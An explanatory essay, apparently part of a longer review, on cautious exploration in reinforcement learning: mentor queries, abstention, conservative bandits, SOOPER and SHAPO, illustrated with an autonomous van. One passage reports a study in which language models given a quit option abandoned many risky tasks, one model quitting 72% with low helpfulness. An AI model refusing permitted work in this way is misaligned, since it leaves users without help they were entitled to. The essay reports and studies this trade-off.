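Plaut calls applying the mentor's answer for one situation to another *local generalisation*. If the agent is in situation s and does what the mentor would have done in situation s′, this may raise the chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's own choice for s, by at most L times the distance between s and s′. L is a constant that the agent need not know.

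Suppose the van comes to water 5 cm deep and its learning program proposes to drive on. The van looks up the nearest example in which the mentor drove on, which was in water 2 cm deep. It has a closer example at 6 cm, but the mentor turned back there, so that example is no evidence that driving on is safe. The nearest relevant example is therefore 3 cm away, and if the threshold ε is 2 cm, the van asks the mentor for help. If the mentor drives through, the van stores the new example and can later cross 4 cm of water alone.

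The van can still make mistakes. At 6.5 cm the driver would turn back, but the program might propose driving on, and the stored example at 5 cm is close enough to permit it. Local generalisation limits the risk this adds. If each centimetre of difference adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, this mistake adds at most 0.15, because the example is 1.5 cm away. The total added risk is therefore at most the number of mistakes times Lε.

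In a 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues build a guarantee around this rule with three *reductions*, each turning a method for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The method starts with any program that predicts the mentor's actions well when it is told the correct action after every step. The agent tells it the correct action only on a random sample of steps, k out of T on average. Because the sample is random, the program makes about T/k times as many mistakes overall as it makes on the sampled steps. If it would make at most 10 mistakes when told every action, and the agent samples about 32,000 of a million steps, the expected total is at most 316.

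Next they add the distance rule. They set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of quantities that describe a situation. For a million steps and n = 1, ε is 0.001, so the 316 mistakes add a total risk of at most 0.32L. For a trillion steps, the same calculation gives 0.01L. The total risk is smaller even though the agent runs a million times longer, because it starts with a stricter threshold.

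### From staying safe to doing the job

An agent that only avoids disaster could be useless, so the last reduction deals with reward in an MDP that never resets and may contain traps. It does not change the algorithm at all. Plaut and colleagues imagine the mentor and the agent starting from the same state and running separately for T steps, and they split the difference in reward into two parts:

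- *State-based regret* is the mentor's reward on its own path, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits.
- *Action-based regret* is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent earns there.

Suppose the van boards the wrong ferry and ends up on an island with few customers. It earns 0.2 per step there, and the driver could do no better from that position. The driver would have stayed in town and earned 0.9 per step. The van's action-based regret on the island is therefore zero, but its state-based regret is 0.7 at every step. The stranded van would count as a success under Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which doesn't account for how the van got there.

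Action-based regret is easy to bound, since the distance rule already keeps the agent's actions nearly as good as the mentor's. For state-based regret, the proof treats each group of states as a possible catastrophe. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, and the same guarantee covers every definition, including "being on the island". The agent's chance of being in any group of states therefore stays close to the mentor's. This works only if the next-state probabilities also satisfy local generalisation. Total regret is then at most T + 1 times the added risk of catastrophe, so regret is sublinear if that risk goes to zero.

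### What the bound allows

For both regret and queries, the final bound is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, a million steps allow about 32,000 queries if n = 1 and about 530,000 if n = 10. The table gives the share of steps on which the agent may ask.

| Quantities that describe a situation (n) | Million steps | Billion steps | Trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
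| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 87% |

At ten steps per second, a trillion steps take about 3,000 years. The same percentages bound the average reward lost per step, so for n = 10 an agent could lose half the available reward over its first million steps. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large n.

The examples have to cover a space, so with ten quantities, halving ε multiplies the number needed by 1,024. A real van might need far fewer, because it spends most of its time on a few roads in fairly ordinary weather. The agent in the theorem also learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues expect that demonstrations recorded before the agent starts could considerably reduce the number of queries.

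Asking more often also reduces the risk. With n = 1, the earlier algorithm of Plaut and colleagues needs about 100,000 queries in a million steps, three times as many as the later one. But its added risk of catastrophe shrinks as T^(−1/3) instead of T^(−1/4), which is 0.01 instead of 0.03 at a million steps.

### A safe but mediocre mentor

Plaut's agents cannot outperform their mentor because they learn only what the mentor would do. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* requires a mentor who never, in any state, takes an action that destroys long-term value. The mentor only needs to take a long-term optimal action occasionally, with at least some fixed probability. Under these conditions, the agent's reward approaches the best that any policy could achieve.

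The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and the mentor. At regular intervals, it draws one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any hypothesis still on the list implies that the mentor would never take that action, and delegates to the mentor if one does.

Suppose two hypotheses remain. In one, a bridge is sound and is the best route, so the driver would cross it at least one time in ten. In the other, the bridge is a trap, so the driver would never cross it. The van plans to cross and delegates to the driver. If the driver crosses, that refutes the trap hypothesis, and the van can then use the bridge. If the driver instead takes the ring road 30 times in a row, and the van began with equal belief in both hypotheses, its probability that the bridge is sound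 falls to at most 4%. The van drops hypotheses that fall below a cut-off, so it can learn that the bridge is a trap without anyone driving onto it, though there is a small risk that it drops the true hypothesis.

An agent that always delegated would not meet Kosoy's standard. Suppose ten routes are all safe, one gives a reward of 1 per trip, the others give none, and the mentor picks a route at random. This mentor meets Kosoy's requirements, but always delegating to it would yield an average reward of 0.1 per trip. Kosoy's agent finds the best route and keeps to it.

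If the agent's horizon 1/(1−γ) is a million steps, the number of delegations is of order 32 and the regret is of order 32,000. These figures leave out important factors. With ten hypotheses, four actions and a mentor who chooses well one time in ten, the horizon must exceed about 300 billion steps before the worst-case regret bound falls below 10% of the maximum reward, and this estimate ignores an unspecified constant. The designers must also choose the agent's settings in advance for one particular discount factor.

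### Trial runs and imitation

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the learner asks for information instead of a mentor's judgement. It specifies a policy and requests a *roll-out*, a record of what happens when that policy runs. For the van, roll-outs could come from a simulator, or from a second van that its owner can afford to lose. In a large class of MDPs with traps, the paper's regret measure grows like √T, and the learner uses only about log T steps of roll-outs. The learner also outperformed standard optimistic algorithms in small grid worlds.

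Log T is small, about 14 for a million steps. But the bounds also contain a quantity that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be, so the guarantee is weakest where mistakes are most severe. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the worst case this quantity makes both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues tested on a travel agent's clients makes almost no assumptions about the world, which may have traps and need not have recognisable states. Its demonstrator may act at random and may change its behaviour over time, as long as its policy is on the imitator's list. The imitator needs no distance between states, because it asks when its models of the demonstrator disagree. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over the imitator's whole life is at most

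A(24/w + 12)/α³

where A is the number of actions and w the prior share of the true model. Here α is the imitator's own cut-off. A model stays in use if its share of belief is at least α times the combined share of that model and all those ranked above it. The bound implies that queries grow no faster than T^(2/3). In the travel agent test, with α at 10⁻¹⁴ and about half a million models, its value is about 10⁵⁰, assuming the models start with equal shares. The imitator asked about 487 times, so the formula is a very poor guide to what the method needs in practice.

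As long as the true model stays in use, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w, or about five in a billion in the test. Cohen and colleagues also prove that events which would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. But even with two actions, w = ½ and α = 0.1, the bound for the first 1,000 steps is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability below about 10⁻²¹⁰⁰.

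| Method | What the mentor provides | Queries in a million steps, ignoring constants | Can the agent surpass the mentor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Its action in the current state | 32,000 (n = 1) or 530,000 (n = 10) | Not guaranteed, as it learns only by copying |
| *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* | Safe actions that are sometimes optimal | 32 | Yes |
| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Trial runs of the agent's own policy | 14 | Yes, since it has no mentor's policy to copy |
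| Cohen and colleagues | Its action in the current situation | 10,000 | No, it aims to match the demonstrator |

The two smallest figures depend on the list of states being finite. Given enough time, an agent can get help in every state on such a list, but a van with a camera can't do this. Kosoy's agent also has to update its beliefs over all its hypotheses, which is practical only because there are finitely many of them.

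### Can an agent tell that it is somewhere new?

The distance rule fails if the agent measures distance badly. A doctor might treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray much like a 3.1 mm spot, but if the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, local generalisation would not hold for a measure based on size. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the two cases would place them far apart. The agent needs only a way to measure how far the current state is from its nearest relevant example, not the description itself. They concede that this amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

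With an imperfect detector, the van could still mistake the flooded underpass for familiar road and not ask for help. But some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues proved that this is impossible even for simple policy classes and fairly random situations.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested real detectors in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent ran straight past it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

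Five of the rules had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five raised its score, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in an unusual place. Trinh and colleagues then tried a standard anomaly detector on both the raw images and the agent's internal representation of them. The detectors did better than the uncertainty rules, but an agent that asked at random moments also clearly beat those rules and roughly matched the detectors.

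Much better rules exist. When Trinh and colleagues trained a rule directly on the test levels using the raw images, the agent asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With a rule trained the same way on its internal representation, the agent asked near ledges, where the coin often was, rather than in response to the coin itself. According to Trinh and colleagues, the representation did not include the coin because the agent could succeed during training by running right. A rule that uses such a representation can't detect that the coin has moved. Similarly, a van that has driven only on dry roads may have no representation of water depth.

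This was one game and one kind of agent, but detection was also difficult in a broader comparison. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agents had no access to the expert during training and met unfamiliar tasks in the test. No method was consistently the best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal rule trained with access to the test.

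Danesh and colleagues also had to choose how readily each agent should ask for help, without letting it practise with the expert. They trained a deliberately weak version of the agent on a few tasks, used the full agent as its expert, and kept the asking rule that worked best for this pair. This worked well enough, and they attribute the remaining gap to the rules being too simple.

A newer method needs no distance measure. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study an imitator that may stop when it can't act reliably in a changed environment. It learns from an expert's states and actions in the old environment, and from only the states the same expert visited in the new one. A small set of *validator* policies then determines when to stop. The imitator rarely stops in the old environment and loses little before it stops in the new one. The number of demonstrations it needs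 does not grow with the length of the task if losses are sparse. But the expert must already have acted in the new environment, and the result covers only what happens before the imitator stops.

### The mentor's policy and the mentor's time

Plaut's agents also have to know the class that contains the mentor's policy. Their bounds assume that the mentor always takes the same action in the same state, but a tired driver may brake later in the evening than in the morning. Adding time of day to the state could account for this, but each added quantity increases n and therefore the number of queries.

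Even a correctly specified policy class can be too large to compute with. Plaut and colleagues' concrete algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the whole class. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million steps, the standard upper bound on the length of that list is about 10⁷⁶. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and that other techniques might avoid writing out the list.

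The theorems count questions but not the time someone must stay available to answer them. At ten steps per second, 32,000 queries in a million steps is one every three seconds for 28 hours, even in the easy case of n = 1. A driver who has to answer that often, each time before the van's next action, saves little effort by not driving. Bunching the questions together would help. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator by Hoque and others that starts asking when its estimated error passes one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The demonstrator answers more questions in total but is interrupted less often.

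With n = 10, the bound allows the learner to ask for help on more than half of the first million steps. At that rate, one driver could not supervise two vans at once. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) starts from the observation that capable mentors can be too costly or impractical at scale.

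## What can a cautious learner do when there is no one to ask?

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Sarah Liaw and Benjamin Plaut remove the mentor. When a situation is too far from the examples the agent knows, it abstains (does nothing), whereas Plaut's earlier agents ask for help.

### Abstain or commit

At each step, the agent meets a situation with n measured features and has two choices. It can abstain for a reward of 0, or commit, which means running a policy trained beforehand. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. Each situation is an independent random draw from the same unknown distribution, so the agent's choices don't affect what it meets next. The agent observes the reward plus some noise after committing, but learns nothing about what committing would have earned when it abstains.

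The origin represents a fully familiar situation, where committing has a positive reward. Distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar situations have similar rewards. Regret is measured against a policy that always makes the better choice.

Suppose the only feature in the van's case is the depth x of water on the road, in units of 10 cm. The van's driving policy earns 1 on dry roads, and with L = 1 each extra 10 cm of water lowers the reward by at most 1. If the reward falls that fast, driving earns 1 − x, so the van should drive through water shallower than 10 cm and stay parked otherwise.

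### Why caution is necessary, and where it fails

Standard algorithms begin by trying every action at least once, and Liaw and Plaut prove that this can lead to infinite expected regret. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, an agent that always commits on the first step has an expected regret of at least L × (average distance) − 1, and some distributions have an infinite average distance. For example, suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible distances adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite.

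The agent has to check how unfamiliar the situation is before its first try. Abstaining for a fixed number of steps first does not help, nor does making the first try with some fixed probability. When the average distance is finite, though, a first try without this check has only a finite expected loss.

The second result concerns an agent that meets only very unfamiliar situations. Let all T situations lie at distance T, and let a fair coin choose between two worlds. In the good world, committing always earns 1. In the bad one, it earns 1 − LT at that distance. The agent can't tell the worlds apart until it commits. If it ever does, there is a probability of ½ that it is in the bad world and loses at least LT − 1. If it never does, there is a probability of ½ that it is in the good world and misses a total reward of T. With q as the probability that it ever commits, its average regret over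 the two worlds is at least

q(LT − 1)/2 + (1 − q)T/2

This is a weighted average of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Both grow in proportion to T, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. (The paper's last line multiplies by the smaller of q and 1 − q, which can be zero, but the weighted average avoids this problem.)

The agent faces Heaven or Hell again, with the option of staying at the fork. At L = 1 and T = 1,000, the agent could find out which world it is in with a single trial, but it might lose 999, almost as much as it could earn in its whole life.

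### Optimism inside a boundary

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains beyond distance ln T from the origin, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, ln T is 13.8, which corresponds to water 1.38 m deep in the van example.

Inside the boundary, the algorithm divides the space into cells with sides T^(−1/(n+2)) long. For the van, these are 1 mm bands of depth. In each cell, the agent averages the rewards it has observed and adds two margins. One allows for noise and shrinks as 1/√k after k commits, and the other allows for variation in reward within the cell. If the total is below zero, the agent counts the cell as harmful and never commits there again. Otherwise it commits.

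The agent is therefore optimistic inside the boundary, where it commits as long as a positive reward is consistent with the data, and pessimistic outside it, where it abstains even without evidence of harm.

The agent discovers serious harm quickly. In a run of a million steps, with noise of standard deviation 1, it typically gives up on a cell with an average reward of −5 after 5 tries. At −1 it needs about 115 tries, and at −0.1 about 14,000, though each of those does little harm.

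But the optimism inside the boundary is risky. The van does not try shallow water first, so if its first flood is 1.3 m deep, it drives straight in. It also tests each band separately, even after finding the bands on either side harmful. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing evidence between neighbouring cells and extending the trusted region around cells that turn out well.

SafeOpt, described in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), similarly starts from inputs known to be safe and uses a known limit on the rate of change to find others. If driving through 5 cm of water were known to earn at least 0.4, the limit might guarantee that 9 cm would earn at least 0. The van could then collect data there and extend the safe region again. According to *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), such methods may never reach the best option if it lies in a safe region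 separate from the starting one.

The boundary limits the average loss from one commit to roughly L ln T, or about 13.8 in the van's case. The formula gives 13.8 whether the designer measures depth in centimetres or metres, so the choice of unit determines whether the van tries water 14 cm or 14 m deep, even though it doesn't change how the regret bound grows with T. The designer therefore has to choose a scale on which a loss of L ln T is bearable.

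### What the regret bound allows

If σ is the size of the noise, the expected regret is of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

The first term is the loss from learning inside the boundary. The agent loses reward in harmful cells until it gives up on them, and may keep losing a little in cells close to break-even. Smaller cells reduce those small losses but leave more cells to test, and the algorithm's cell size balances these two effects.

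This term gets much worse as the number of features grows. The table gives the approximate number of cells for a million steps, and the number of steps after which the first term falls below T. Until then, the bound is no better than always abstaining, which has regret of at most T. The figures assume L + σ² = 1 and ignore constants.

| Features of a situation (n) | Cells inside the boundary | Steps before the bound is informative |
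|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,800 | 24 million |
| 2 | 600,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 44 million | 10³⁹ |
| 10 | 10¹⁷ | 10³⁹⁰ |

At ten steps per second, 24 million steps take about four weeks. Three features already produce more cells than a million-step run has steps, so the agent could meet a new cell almost every time and never learn to avoid any of them.

The second term is the reward the agent gives up by abstaining outside the boundary, at most 1 per step. If the chance of a distance of r or more is e^(−r), on average the agent meets only one situation outside the boundary in its whole run. If the chance falls as 1/r, it abstains on about 7% of steps in a run of a million and 3.6% in a run of a trillion. For any fixed distribution this share goes to zero as runs get longer, so the total regret is sublinear, but with heavy tails the share shrinks very slowly. A designer who knows how heavy the tail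 is can move the boundary further out, but this allows larger losses inside it.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one feature and up to 500,000 steps. They drew situations either from a bell curve or from the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its average distance is infinite. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. For comparison, they ran a standard optimistic algorithm for similar problems and two fixed rules, always commit and always abstain.

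Both the optimistic and the cautious algorithm did well when committing was always good. When the reward fell with distance, the optimistic algorithm still did well on the bell curve, because very distant situations were rare. It failed badly only when the reward fell and the tails were heavy, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. In 500,000 Cauchy draws, there is an even chance that the farthest lies more than 450,000 units away. Committing there once would lose more than three times what a perfect agent earns in the whole run, which is roughly 140,000.

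The cautious algorithm did well in all four cases, but the simulations do not test the problem of many features. Liaw and Plaut also found no other risk-sensitive algorithm they could compare fairly with theirs.

### Exploring on a budget

An agent with a reliable default can instead limit how far it falls behind that default. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. In a *bandit* problem, the agent repeatedly picks from a set of actions, and its choices do not affect later rounds. At every step t, the agent's total expected reward must be at least (1 − f)μ₀t, where μ₀ is the default's average reward and f is the fraction the agent may lose. The agent's budget is the amount by which its total exceeds this minimum.

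If the van's usual route earns 0.5 per trip and f is 0.1, each usual trip adds 0.05 to the budget. An unknown route might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the learner can try it once after nine usual trips. As the learner finds that the new route is better than the worst case, it lowers its estimate of how much budget the earlier trials used, which leaves more for further trials.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate. It then makes a cautious estimate of the budget after that action, and takes the default instead if the result is negative. With K alternatives and n rounds, its regret is of order √(Kn) + K/(fμ₀), ignoring logarithms. For K = 4 and a million rounds, the first term is 2,000 and the second, which comes from caution, is only 80. A simpler method that saves up the whole budget before exploring would need about 40,000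 default rounds to do so. Wu and colleagues also prove that extra regret of order K/(fμ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the agent has to meet its target only at the end.

The agent gives up little here because no action has an average reward below 0, which limits how much a trial can lose. If a trial could lose 1,000, the van would need about 20,000 trips to build up enough reward to cover the loss. If losses had no limit, it could never build up enough. Liaw and Plaut's agent does not need a fixed limit on losses because there is a limit on how fast they grow with distance.

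The default must also keep the agent from running out of money. In *The Survival Bandit Problem*, Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022) study an agent that has no safe action and must stop permanently when its money runs out. If it starts with 5 units and every action has at least a 40% chance of losing a unit each round, every policy has at least a 1% chance of ruin within five rounds. They prove that no policy achieves sublinear regret on all such problems. The agent must make its early choices with almost no data, and a bad choice may ruin it before it can use what it has learned.

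Budgets are harder to manage when actions change the agent's state. If the van takes a ferry to an island with few customers, going back to its usual policy there may not rebuild the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the agent can't meet its target. Their algorithm has a regret guarantee, but they assume an ergodic MDP, which rules out traps.

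A fallback can also stop the agent from learning. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, consider a system that shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. Pairing the default with itself is safe but gives no information, so they pair it with an informative alternative and count only the better item towards the safety target. The van can't do this because it can't drive two routes at once.

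### A safe fallback and gradual harm

Both approaches need a fallback that is known to be safe. Parking is safe for a van at its depot, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may kill the patient. Designers can also prepare a cautious policy for the agent to switch to, as in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026).

The agent also has to use the fallback at the right time. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 language models the option of quitting in 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and risky tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. Just mentioning the option raised average safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling the models when they *must* quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but helpfulness was low to begin with. Claude 4 Sonnet, whose safety improved the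 most, quit 72% of the tasks and scored about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness with or without the instruction.

Harm must also grow gradually enough for the agent to notice it before it becomes fatal. This means that each trial has a limited loss in conservative bandits, and that L is small in Liaw and Plaut's model. Suppose water reaches the van's engine at 50 cm, and 1 cm of extra depth lowers the reward by 1,000. L would have to be 10,000 per 10 cm, and the possible loss from one commit inside the boundary would rise from about 14 to about 138,000. The measure of distance must also reflect the danger, or the flooded underpass may fall well inside the boundary.

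Liaw and Plaut concede that any error in their model can be repaired given a long enough time horizon. A loss of a million wipes out everything an agent could earn in a million steps, but only 0.1% of what it could earn in a billion. The agent also keeps encountering new situations after any loss, which a wrecked van cannot do. They suggest that models with inescapable traps would capture errors that no amount of time can repair.

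## What happens when pessimistic exploration is tried in practice?

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Manuel Wendl, Yarden As and colleagues built a learner called SOOPER that can fall back on a slow, careful policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. They tested it in simulation and on a remote-controlled car.

### A careful policy in reserve

SOOPER receives two signals, a reward to maximise and a separate cost that measures harm. In one simulated task, each step inside a hazard zone adds 1 to the cost. The designers set a budget for the expected total cost of an episode. SOOPER keeps a model of how its actions change its state, with a margin of error for each prediction. The plausible set contains every model within those margins.

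Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the predicted cost of taking the action and then letting the careful policy finish the episode. Finding the worst model in the plausible set would take too much computation, so SOOPER instead adds a penalty for each future step, proportional to the margin of error at that step. Wendl and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate is at least as high as the worst case. If the total reaches the budget, the careful policy acts instead.

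Suppose the van has used 4 of its budget of 10. Its next action and a careful drive home are predicted to use 3 more, and the penalty for uncertainty adds 2. The total is 9, so the van takes the action. With a penalty of 4, the total would be 11, and the careful policy would take over. Garcelon and colleagues had warned that an action can look safe for one step but lead somewhere bad. SOOPER's check accounts for this because it includes the whole drive home.

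SOOPER trains its main policy on simulated runs in its own model, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the careful policy would take over, and SOOPER credits it with the lowest reward the careful policy could plausibly earn from there. A plan scores well if it earns more than this reward without triggering the check. SOOPER also adds a bonus for reaching states where the model is uncertain. Real data from those states narrow the margins of error, so more actions pass the check later.

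Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within its budget in every episode, including the first. Its regret over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2) × √N, where Γ measures how much one can learn about the dynamics from the observations. The regret is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which is realistic for very smooth dynamics.

The proofs assume resets, margins of error that contain the true values, and a careful policy whose cost from every state is no higher than the best safe policy's. A policy trained on dry roads may not meet this last condition if the learner has just driven the van onto ice. The budget also limits only the expected cost, so if a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, the budget allows a crash in one episode out of 100.

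Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the careful policy had trained on. They compared it with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with two standard methods that give no safety guarantee during learning. SOOPER stayed within its cost budget throughout training on all five tasks, and it performed at least as well as every other method that did so. The measured cost was an average over 128 runs, so individual runs could still exceed the budget.

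The real car made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre used up more of the safety budget at higher speed. Over five repetitions, SOOPER finished with about twice the careful policy's reward and stayed within the budget throughout.

The careful policy also sped up learning. In a navigation task with a smaller target than the one used in training, Wendl and colleagues replaced the careful policy with a rule that only braked the robot. The robot stayed within its safety limit but learned more slowly. Agents that learned their main policy from scratch did not converge within 200 episodes.

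The working version uses several neural networks as its model and treats their disagreement as the margin of error. It loses the formal guarantees because no theorem ensures that the truth lies within this margin. It still runs the check before each action, but the check is only as reliable as the margin.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about harm

SOOPER is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. To see why it needs a separate signal for each, suppose the van can take its usual route or one of two streets it has never driven down.

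| Route | Minutes saved | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 3 | 0 |
| Street A | 0 to 10 | 0 to 20% |
| Street B | 0 to 6 | 0 to 1% |

If the designers include harm in the reward by counting a crash as 100 minutes lost, street A is worth between −20 and 10 minutes and street B between −1 and 6. An optimistic van picks street A, because its best case assumes both a fast road and no crashes. A pessimistic van never leaves the usual route. If the designers instead set a separate 2% limit on the worst plausible crash risk, the van rules out street A, compares the best cases of the remaining routes and tries street B.

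Wendl and colleagues credit Bura and colleagues (2022) with an earlier method of this kind for small problems whose states fit in a table. Sebastian Curi and colleagues had already combined optimism and pessimism in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), but for a different purpose. Their agent trains against an imaginary adversary and has no separate measure of harm. It uses optimistic and pessimistic estimates of its performance to explore both sides' options. Curi and colleagues proved regret bounds for the method and found that its policies often did better than those of ordinary learners even without an adversary, which they attribute to better exploration.

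Wendl and colleagues point out that a separate cost also stops an agent from accepting harm in exchange for reward. But somebody has to define that cost, whereas the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* needed no description of what counts as bad. If SOOPER's cost covers only collisions, standing water adds nothing to it, and the bonus for uncertainty would draw the van towards the water. A broader cost such as "damage to the van" would include the flooded underpass, as long as the model's margin of error is wide there.

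### Pessimism about the policy itself

Many learners have no model of the world and just adjust a policy network after each batch of experience. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) makes these adjustments pessimistic. When a network has been trained on little data about a situation, it could easily have ended up with slightly different weights, some of which would perform worse. SHAPO improves the policy as if it had one of these worse sets of weights.

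The method first finds the small change in the weights that would lower estimated performance the most while keeping the policy's behaviour nearly the same. It then calculates which direction would improve performance at those worse weights, and moves the *original* weights in that direction. Mani and colleagues prove that, under a bell-curve approximation, the worse weights are the most likely ones among those with performance in, say, the bottom 5%.

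Compared with ordinary learning, SHAPO responds more strongly to bad results from rare actions and less strongly to good ones. The paper calculates the size of this effect for a simple policy that draws its actions from a bell curve. At the setting used as an illustration, if an action is three standard deviations from the policy's usual one, a bad result changes the policy about 30% more than it would in ordinary learning, and a good result changes it about 24% less. At one standard deviation, the difference is only about 1%.

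Mani and colleagues keep the size of the perturbation fixed during training, which makes the agent more pessimistic as it learns. The weights become more certain as data accumulate, so a perturbation of the same size represents a less likely version of the policy. By their formula, a perturbation that corresponds to the worst 16% of versions after 100 independent samples corresponds to the worst 0.08% after 1,000. They also tried shrinking the perturbation to keep the percentage constant, and both schedules beat the unmodified algorithm.

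Researchers added SHAPO to four existing safe-learning algorithms and tested them on two navigation tasks and two running tasks, with five training runs each. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every task. It also reduced safety violations in the worst episodes, although in the Walker2d running task the 95th percentile stayed near one fall per episode. The gain in safety came from changing how the policy learned. Applying a similar perturbation only to the value estimates did not make exploration safer and sometimes increased safety violations.

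SHAPO does not guarantee safety during training. It changes how much the agent learns from a fall, so the runners still had to fall to learn. For a van on a real road, SHAPO would need to be combined with something like SOOPER's check.

### Low estimates and missed discoveries

Many learning algorithms are pessimistic for reasons unrelated to safety. A network that estimates the value of actions makes errors, and a policy trained to maximise those estimates will favour actions that the network overrates. The common remedy is *clipped double Q-learning*, which trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates as the learning target. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that underestimation is usually less harmful than overestimation, because it may slow improvement but does not drive the policy towards actions whose estimated value is falsely high.

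The slowdown happens because the two networks' estimates differ most for unfamiliar actions. Suppose the networks estimate the value of the usual route at 5 and 5.2, and of a new route at 3 and 9. The new route has the higher average, 6, but its lower estimate is 3, compared with 5 for the usual route. The van therefore stays on the usual route and never collects the data that would show which estimate of the new route was right. Ciosek and colleagues described this effect in 2019 and called it pessimistic underexploration.

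Researchers are now trying to remove some of this pessimism. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) replaces the lower estimate with a weighted average of the lower and higher estimates and proves that the method still converges to the correct values. In the example, the van would try the new route if the lower estimate had less than about 66% of the weight.

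According to *A Tutorial* (2025), the overestimation that clipping prevents would by itself be harmless or even useful for exploration, but it makes the value network's weights grow out of control, and the network then stops learning. If this is right, normalising the network's internal features or periodically resetting the network might prevent this failure without the pessimism.

Wendl and colleagues tested more directly how much reward is lost to pessimism by varying SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty in a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. Larger penalties kept the cost within budget more reliably and lowered reward only somewhat. SOOPER is pessimistic only about the cost, and its bonus for uncertainty keeps it exploring. When they varied that bonus, a moderate value gave the lowest regret. With too little, the agent failed to widen its safe region, and with too much, it spent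 its episodes exploring instead of earning reward.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

These methods need an estimate of where their predictions are unreliable. A popular way to get one is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works.

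In one experiment, ten networks were trained on a curve with data in separate clusters. Between the clusters, where there was no training data, their predictions agreed closely and the estimated uncertainty collapsed. Adding a fixed random network to each one, a standard way to keep their predictions different, did not help because the added networks were close to straight lines across the gap. Adding random waves worked better, and the uncertainty then grew with distance from the data. Designers have to choose the wavelength, and so decide how far apart two situations must be before evidence about one is of little use in predicting the other. Plaut and colleagues' distance rule depends on a similar judgement.

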